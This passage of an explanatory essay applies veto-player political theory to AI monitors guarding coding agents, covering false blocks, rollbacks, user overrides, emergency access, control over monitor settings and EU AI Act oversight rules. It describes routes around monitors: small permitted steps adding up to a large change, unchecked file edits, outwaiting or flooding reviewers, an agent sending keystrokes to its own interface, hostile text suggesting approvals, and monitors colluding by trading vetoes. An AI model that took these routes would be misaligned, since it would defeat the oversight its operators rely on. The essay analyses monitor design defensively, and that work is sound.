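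The outcome can therefore depend on what came first. If the pizza committee starts with plain cheese and someone offers pepperoni before mushroom, it switches to pepperoni and keeps it. If two teams each have a veto over a shared configuration file, the original setting may stay for years even though neither team chose it.

### Members who trade their vetoes

Wentworth later withdrew part of the argument. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had objected that Wentworth's model of markets let traders exchange goods but not make contracts. Suppose one deal would hurt the first trader a little and help the second a lot, and another deal would do the reverse. Traders who could veto each deal separately would block both, though they would both do better by agreeing in advance to accept the pair. Soares expected competent traders to find such agreements, so that the market would eventually act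 like a single agent with a consistent ranking.

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) develops this reply with two people, David and John, who share a pizza. They start with cheese, receive three offers of a different pizza, and swap only if both prefer the new one. The last two columns of the table show how often they end with each pizza if every offer is equally likely to be any of the other four.

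| Pizza | Value to David | Value to John | Final pizza, separate vetoes | Final pizza, with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 21.9% | 26.6% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 57.8% | 57.8% |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Under the contract, John gives up the veto on mushroom-to-anchovy swaps. In return, a random draw made before the offers begin gives David a two-in-three chance of losing the veto on anchovy-to-pepperoni swaps. With these odds, they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but the chance of pepperoni rises by nearly five percentage points and the chance of mushroom falls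 by the same amount, so both are better off on average.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group with incomplete preferences has a reason to keep making such contracts until its preferences are effectively complete. They acknowledge that members who expect different offers may not find odds that suit them both, and that the bargaining can break down. They also acknowledge that the members in the example are oddly inconsistent, since they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they decide on a swap.

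Petersen (2023) argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent can avoid missing gains without completing its preferences. Suppose the agent has A+ and can exchange it for B, then exchange B for A, a slightly worse version of A+. It can't rank B against A+ or A. An agent that treats "no preference" as permission to take either option might make both exchanges and end up with A. Petersen's rule has the agent compare whole plans in advance and discard any plan with a worse outcome than another. It may then choose A+ or B, but not A.

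Wentworth objected in the comments that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that an agent offered the same choice again might pick the other option, so one choice doesn't reveal a ranking. They disagree partly because they define "no preference" differently. Wentworth takes it to mean that the agent refuses to trade, whereas Petersen lets the agent choose either option. A committee with vetoes can't choose either option, because the member who would lose by a swap blocks it. Petersen's result shows that incomplete preferences need not waste opportunities, but it doesn't prevent that waste in a committee that votes on one swap at a time.

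AI monitors can waste opportunities in the same way. Suppose an agent wants to move a database to a more reliable server, which requires a minute of downtime. A monitor that protects availability may block the shutdown, even though the whole plan would improve availability. Showing the monitors the full plan could solve this, but they would still have to check that the agent followed it.

Letting monitors trade vetoes would be a mistake. When David and John make a contract, each gives up some of his own preferences and gets something in return. But if a monitor that guards passwords allowed some leaks in return for another monitor's silence about deleted backups, the two would be colluding, and both the leaks and the deletions would harm users. An operator who sees that two rules together block useful work can change the rules directly.

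### Do monitors act like veto players?

Most monitors judge whether an action is permitted, not whether they would prefer its outcome. So they can agree completely about which outcomes are desirable and still block a lot of work because their rules are too broad or they make mistakes.

An extra monitor makes no difference if all the monitors apply their rules exactly and it forbids only actions that the others already forbid. Similarly, adding a party with moderate views to a legislature need not make policy harder to change. But if monitors make errors, even one with the same rules as another can mistakenly block actions that the others allow.

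Permission rules can still conflict as preferences do. Suppose one rule forbids keeping customer records for more than 30 days and another forbids deleting them within 90. A 60-day-old record already violates the first rule, but if the agent tries to delete it, the monitor enforcing the second rule blocks the deletion. The record stays because the monitor enforcing the first rule can only block actions, and keeping a record isn't an action.

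Now suppose the storage system deletes every record after 30 days unless the agent renews it. Renewal is an action, so the monitor enforcing the 30-day rule blocks it, and the system deletes the record, which violates the other rule. The rules and monitors are the same in both cases, but the outcomes are opposite. By deciding which actions need approval, the operator therefore also decides what happens when monitors disagree.

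The status quo can change even when a monitor blocks an action. For example, websites need valid security certificates, which expire. If a monitor blocks the agent from renewing one, visitors will soon see warnings or be unable to reach the site. In such cases, the block allows a change that nobody would have approved as an action.

Small changes can also pass where large ones would be blocked. In the log example, Privacy, Finance and Support could agree to cut the period from 30 days to 28 but not to 15. Tsebelis uses a related model of the US system to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health-care plan failed while smaller changes later passed. However, even repeated small steps can't take veto players far against their will. Support's ideal is 25 days, and it approves a step only if the new period is closer to 25 than the old one. Starting from 30, the period can therefore never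 fall to 20 days or below, however many steps the departments take.

A monitor that only checks whether each change is permitted may not prevent a large change made in small steps. If its rule forbids cutting a 30-day period by more than five days at a time, an agent can reduce the period to zero in six permitted steps. The same rule may also block a single large cut that is sensible. To prevent harmful gradual reductions, the operator can have the monitor compare each proposal with a fixed starting point instead of the latest setting. The monitor then needs a reliable record of that starting point, and someone has to update it after a legitimate change.

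Agents can also look for a way around a veto. When President Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances from France's right-wing majority, the majority passed the same measures through parliament as laws, which the president could not veto. Claude's file edits in the test by Ji and colleagues also escaped a veto because they went unchecked. Whether an any-monitor rule preserves the status quo therefore depends on whether the monitors cover every practical way of changing it.

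### How long do strict vetoes last?

A veto can preserve the status quo only as long as the veto itself exists. In *Equilibrium Veto Players*, Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015. Eight had a legislative institution with an absolute or near-absolute veto over ordinary laws. Seven of these institutions were upper houses, and the eighth was a Finnish rule that let one-third of parliament suspend a law until after the next election.

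Ganghof and Eppner scored each institution on how much it restricted governments beyond its formal power to veto laws. For example, an upper house scored higher if it could dismiss the government and lower if the government could dissolve it. Six of the institutions scored 4 out of 6, and the other two scored 2.

| | Lost or weakened veto | No major reform by 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| More restrictive | Belgium, Finland, Sweden | Italy, Japan, Netherlands |
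| Less restrictive | none | Australia, Germany |

The table alone is weak evidence. If three of the eight institutions had lost their vetoes at random, there would have been a 36 percent chance that both of the less restrictive ones kept theirs. Australia and Germany are also federal countries with constitutions that are hard to amend, which may have protected their upper houses.

The cases are more informative when compared by how often the veto was likely to obstruct a government. Ganghof and Eppner measured the share of possible governments with a majority in both the main chamber and the institution with the veto, or in neither. The share was 90 percent or more in Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, so their strict vetoes had seldom mattered. In Australia, Germany and Finland it was between 71 and 76 percent. Finland was the only one of those three with a highly restrictive institution,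 and the only one to abolish its veto.

Belgium does not fit this explanation. Its share was 97 percent, and its Senate lost its veto mainly because the country was becoming more federal. In Italy, falling agreement between the chambers contributed to an attempt to weaken the Senate, but voters rejected the reform in December 2016.

Ganghof and Eppner conclude that strict vetoes which often conflict with the majority may be self-defeating unless the constitution is extremely hard to change. The same reasoning suggests that a strict monitor is likely to last if it rarely blocks what users want to do, or if it can veto only a narrow set of actions. In 2006, Germany tried to narrow the absolute veto of its upper house, the Bundesrat, by reducing the share of laws subject to it.

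People may also respond to a veto by choosing partners who won't use it against them. Under the more restrictive institutions, a possible coalition that controlled the veto was about 2.5 times as likely to form a government as one that didn't, other things being equal. An operator choosing between monitors could similarly favour the one that objects least. Any monitor could then still block an action, but the monitors would be more lenient.

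It's less clear how much an operator gains by making a veto hard to remove. In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021), Tsebelis argues that recent studies found no effect of amendment rules because their methods were flawed. *Changing the Rules* draws on more than 100 democracies to argue that constitutional amendments are rare and minor only where the amendment rules are strict. But Ganghof and Eppner cite a comparison of 88 veto institutions that found only weak evidence that strict amendment rules protect such institutions. Finland's constitution was fairly hard to amend, yet its minority veto was removed once everyone whose consent was needed wanted reform.

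Software vetoes are usually much easier to remove. Many users already bypass checks that interrupt them, and an administrator can often disable a monitor by changing a setting. A company can reserve that setting for a few administrators, which stops other users from turning off the monitor but not administrators who also want it gone. Monitors would be harder to remove if they could veto changes to themselves, but then they could also stop people from correcting them.

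## Can humans overrule a block, and can monitors block humans?

Human control over an agent with monitors involves three separate properties:

1. Monitors can stop the agent.
2. A human can reverse a monitor's block.
3. Monitors can't obstruct a human who halts, repairs or modifies the system.

The any-monitor rule guarantees only that monitors can stop the agent. It can make human control harder, because a repair is an action that a monitor can block.

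### A rollback that any monitor can veto

Suppose an agent releases a new version of an online shop's payment software, and no monitor blocks it. The new version charges some customers twice. An engineer notices and halts the agent, but the faulty version will keep overcharging customers until someone replaces it.

The engineer tells the agent to restore the previous version. This takes three actions: force-pushing the old code to the release branch, undoing a change to the customer database and deploying the old version to the live servers. A server rule may block the force-push, a database monitor may block the deletion of the column that the release added, and a language model may block the unscheduled deployment. Any one of these blocks can keep the faulty version running.

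Even working monitors can block a rollback, because it discards recent work, overwrites shared history and changes a live system, much as sabotage would. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's classifier blocks several kinds of action by default, including force-pushes, production deployments, database migrations and changes to the switches that turn features on or off for customers. Engineers use all of these to undo bad releases.

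False-block rates from ordinary work are therefore a poor guide to how often repairs will be wrongly blocked. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode wrongly blocked 34.8 percent of harmless actions on production systems and other shared resources. If a repair took three such actions and errors were independent, it would have only a 28 percent chance of avoiding a block. At the 0.4 percent rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary work, the chance would be 99 percent. For most real repairs, the chance is probably between these figures.

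The table shows four ways to set up the system. In all of them, monitors can stop the agent.

| Arrangement | Can the engineer release the agent's blocked repair? | Can monitors obstruct the engineer? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors check everyone's actions, with no override | No | Yes |
| The engineer can release single actions, but changing a monitor needs every monitor's consent | Yes | Yes, a faulty monitor can veto its own removal |
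| Monitors check only the agent, and the engineer has separate access to the servers and monitors | No | No |
| The same, and the engineer can also release blocked actions | Yes | No |

Whether the engineer can do the repair by hand depends on where each monitor runs. A classifier inside the agent's software checks only what the agent does. A rule on the server also applies to the engineer's commands, unless the engineer's account is exempt, as administrators' accounts are by default on GitHub.

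Sometimes a block leads to a better repair. For example, Git can undo a release by adding a new change that reverses the old one, which preserves the history and needs no force-push. Deploying the new change would still need every monitor's consent.

### How users release a blocked action

Codex lets users challenge a denial, but its reviewer makes the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user who types "/approve" can choose one of up to ten recent denials to retry once. The approval covers only that exact action. Codex sends the action back to the reviewer with a note that the user has approved it. The reviewer treats the approval as evidence and can still deny the action if the policy doesn't allow users to overrule that kind of denial.

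Claude Code users can lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, as long as they name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough, but permission that also names the branch can be. Users can also choose a recent denial from a list and let Claude retry the action.

Anthropic divides the classifier's rules into soft and hard denials. A specific request from the user, or an exception in the settings, can override a soft denial, such as the one for force-pushes. Neither can override a hard denial, such as the built-in rule against sending private data to outsiders. Anthropic says the user can still proceed after a hard denial, but only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

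| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| How a user releases a denial | Chooses it from a list | Names the action and its target, or chooses it from a list |
| What the approval covers | One retry of the exact action | One action, unless the user grants standing permission |
| Can the monitor still refuse? | Yes, if the policy forbids the override | Yes, under a hard denial |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session |
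| What happens at the limit | Codex ends the turn | Claude Code asks the user to approve actions, and returns to auto mode after an approval |

A turn is the agent's work in response to one message. The two limits detect different problems. Claude Code's count grows throughout a session, so at a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 denials after about 5,000 reviewed actions. It would almost never reach Codex's limit of 10 denials in 50 reviews. An agent denied on every sixth review would reach Claude Code's limit after 120 reviews but would never reach either of Codex's limits.

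These limits matter most when nobody is there to respond. In March 2026, Anthropic said that an unattended run ended once it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action but lets the run continue, so a series of false blocks no longer ends an overnight task, but an agent attempting something harmful can keep trying.

A block can also be harder to overrule when the monitor fails than when it judges the action unsafe. If Claude Code's classifier returns an answer that the software can't read, the software denies the action but doesn't add it to the list of recent denials, so the user can't approve it from that list. *Add guardian approval MVP*, an early change to Codex's code, likewise made the reviewer refuse an action after a timeout or any other review error. Codex now reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't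 prove an action unsafe.

### When stopping does harm

Blocking an action may be unsafe, even though it prevents the agent from doing anything new. Similarly, Lundteigen and Rausand give two examples in which an unneeded activation of a safety system could be dangerous. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, nevertheless counts such an activation as a "safe failure".

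A safety device that activates by mistake can create a hazard. A production separator is a vessel that separates the oil, gas and water from a well. If a valve on its outlet closes by mistake while the well keeps flowing into it, pressure or liquid can build up. An airbag that inflates during normal driving could cause a crash. Lundteigen and Rausand also warn that shutting down and restarting put excessive stress on equipment.

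A monitor can cause the first kind of harm by blocking one action while the rest of the system continues. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database and has switched off the old one. If a monitor then stops the agent from switching on the new one, customers keep placing orders that the shop can't record. The airbag is more like a monitor that takes action itself, for example by shutting down a program it wrongly flags as dangerous.

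Monitors are more likely to stop a longer task at a bad moment. Together, the three example monitors wrongly block 2.97 percent of harmless actions. If errors are independent from one action to the next, a harmless ten-step move has a 3 percent chance of being blocked before it starts and a 23 percent chance of being blocked partway through.

An operator can reduce the damage from a block by choosing the order of the steps. Suppose an agent has to replace a leaked password. If it cancels the old password first, a block on the next step leaves the service unable to log in. If it creates and distributes the new password first, a block on cancelling the old one leaves the service running and the leaked password still working, as before.

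Another option is to have the rollback approved in advance. Before each release, engineers can test the commands that would undo it and submit those exact commands to the monitors. If the monitors approve them and the release fails, an engineer can run the rollback without another review. The approval should expire once the release has proved sound, because someone could later misuse the rollback to remove a security fix.

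### What happens when nobody answers?

A block that waits for a human needs a default outcome in case the human never responds. For example, when a command in Claude Code's auto mode would delete a critical directory, such as the user's home directory, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal and denies the command if the user doesn't respond within two minutes. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three such prompts time out in a session, Claude Code denies further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message.

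Denial is a sensible default for a deletion, because someone can delete the files later, but a poor one for the payment rollback, because the shop keeps overcharging customers until the rollback runs.

How long a repair should wait depends on the cost of delay. Let p be the chance that the repair is harmful, H the damage it would then do, c the cost of each hour's delay and w the expected further wait for a reviewer. If the reviewer will decide correctly, waiting is worthwhile as long as

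p × H > (1 − p) × c × w

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and only one of the three example monitors objects, p is 0.33 percent, so waiting is worthwhile if w is less than H / (306c). Suppose a harmful repair would do as much damage as 306 more hours of the fault. The engineer should wait if a reviewer is likely to arrive within an hour, but should run the repair if the reviewer will take a day.

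The formula doesn't include the time already lost, so a block's age alone is not a reason to let the action run, although a long silence may mean that nobody will review it. Automatically running the action at a deadline would also let an agent get past a monitor by waiting, or by sending reviewers more requests than they can answer in time. It is safer to pass the request to a second person at the deadline, or take a limited step that people approved in advance, such as pausing payments.

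A human's instruction to stop can also stop working. If a user tells Claude to wait for a review before deploying, the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation. When the software shortens a long conversation to save space, it may remove the user's message, and the classifier then no longer enforces the restriction. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which doesn't depend on the conversation.

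### Emergency access

In an emergency, many hospitals let a doctor open a patient's record without the usual permission. The software logs who opened the record and why, and someone checks the reason afterwards. Engineers call this break-glass access, after the glass that covers a fire alarm. A company could give its engineers a similar way to repair a system that monitors have blocked.

A company has to set up human overrides before an emergency. Claude Code users can switch to approving actions by hand at any time, but they can't switch a running session to the mode that skips most checks unless they made that mode available at launch. Administrators can also forbid that mode. An organisation's deny rules apply in every mode, so a company that forbids Claude to force-push needs to decide who can do it by hand if an emergency happens at night.

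Emergency access should go to a named person, cover only the affected system and end after a set time. The agent shouldn't have the credentials, or it could use them to lift a block on its own actions. The emergency log also needs protection. Codex keeps records of its reviews on the user's machine by default. Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from altering session records, but the user can still edit them. A company can send the emergency log to a separate server, where neither the agent nor the engineer can change it.

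Logging can discourage careless decisions and help others repair the damage from bad ones, though it doesn't prevent them. It can also reveal a bad rule. For example, if engineers need emergency access for most rollbacks, the company should change the rule that blocks rollbacks.

### Should overrides be easy?

The main argument for easy overrides is that the people responsible for a system should have authority over it. They often know things a monitor can't see, such as a failure in the payment software. The argument against easy overrides is that a user who is in a hurry or has been deceived may approve harm. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise or are tired of reviewing. The weak results of Anthropic's paid testers also support this argument.

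Overrides are useful only if users release harmless blocked actions more readily than harmful ones, but users don't need to judge perfectly. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor has auto mode's published error rates. In a million actions, it would block 83 harmful ones and about 4,000 harmless ones.

| Share of blocks that users release | Harmful actions released | Harmless actions released | Harmless per harmful |
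|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of harmful, 10% of harmless | 8.3 | 400 | 48 |
| 10% of harmful, 50% of harmless | 8.3 | 2,000 | 240 |

If users can't tell harmful blocked actions from harmless ones, letting them override blocks is worthwhile only if a harmful action is less than 48 times as bad as a false block. If they are five times as likely to release a harmless action as a harmful one, the limit rises to 240.

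Refusing overrides can also let harmful actions through, because frustrated users may switch the monitor off. If they did so in a tenth of sessions, about as many harmful actions would get through as the overrides shown in the table let through.

Claude Code's requirement that users name the target is a reasonable compromise, because someone who can name the branch probably knows more about the command than someone who clicks "yes". This protection is weaker if the agent suggests the wording, because the user can then copy it without understanding it. An agent that has read hostile text might suggest the approval that an attacker needs.

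Codex's second review offers some protection when a user has been deceived into overriding a block, but it also allows a mistaken monitor to reject an informed user's override. This is easier to accept if users have another way to act, such as running the command themselves. If a monitor can both reject an engineer's override and block the engineer's own commands, it has more authority than the engineer.

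The software also has to verify that an approval comes from a person. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*, a copy of Claude Code's release notes, lists a fix for a bug that caused the program to treat messages from scheduled tasks and other software as keyboard input. After the fix, these messages could no longer approve a pending action. Claude Code's classifier also blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to its own interface, which the agent could otherwise use to change its permissions.

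Halting the agent should be easier than releasing a blocked action. Tricking a user into halting an agent usually causes a delay, but tricking them into approving a deletion may permanently destroy data. An operator can require a second person to approve overrides for actions that are hard to undo, though this would be excessive for a false block on a test file.

### Who may change the monitors?

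Anyone who can remove a monitor or lower its sensitivity can let through every action it would have blocked. Claude Code divides this power among several parties.

| Who | What they can change |
|---|---|
| Administrators | Add rules that developers can't remove, and forbid whole modes |
| Developers | Add their own rules and exceptions, and replace the built-in rules |
| Files in a shared project | Nothing in the classifier's rule settings |
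| Anthropic | Change the built-in rules in new versions, and turn auto mode off remotely |

Claude Code ignores classifier rule settings in a project's own settings files because someone could otherwise hide an exception in code that a developer downloads. A developer's own exception can still override an organisation's soft denial, and developers can remove the built-in hard denial against sending out private data by writing a new list of hard denials that omits the defaults. An administrator who wants a restriction that developers can't override has to use a deny rule in the organisation's managed settings, which Claude Code applies before it consults the classifier.

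Codex also lets users write their own review policy, but an organisation's policy takes precedence. OpenAI requires its own staff to keep Codex inside a sandbox, according to the company's *Running Codex safely*. Superagentic AI's coding agent has a stricter order of authority, in which permissions a user grants for a session cannot override a hard denial.

These arrangements make it easier to add restrictions than to remove them. That is safer in the short term, but rules can accumulate after the reasons for them have gone, and each one could block a later change. An operator can give new rules an expiry date, so that someone has to decide whether to keep them.

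Monitors shouldn't be able to block their own removal. But if one administrator can remove every monitor, an attacker who takes over that person's account can too. To address both problems, a company can let any engineer on duty halt the agent, suspend a monitor and repair the system by hand, but require a second person's agreement to restart the agent without that monitor.

Changes to settings also have to reach agents that are already running. Before version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, a session already in auto mode stayed there until it ended, even if an administrator turned the mode off. These sessions now leave auto mode when the new setting reaches them.

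### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. An agent that tidies software branches would not normally qualify, but one that ranks job applicants would. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

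- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The requirement for a safe state exists because stopping an agent can do harm. A button that halts an agent halfway through moving a database might not meet that requirement.

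The article doesn't mention monitors, so it's less clear whether people must be able to reverse a monitor's block. Suppose an agent decides that someone is entitled to a welfare payment, but a monitor built into the same system stops the payment. The block could count as part of the system's output, in which case the official in charge would have to be able to reverse it. Under a narrower reading, the requirement would apply only to the agent's decision. The article also doesn't explicitly require monitors to leave people free to repair or modify the system.

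The article adds something close to an any-monitor rule for humans when systems identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. An organisation can't act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so either can block the action by refusing. The law allows exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum work where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

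None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. But companies that provide high-risk systems intended for public authorities, and the authorities that use them, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.
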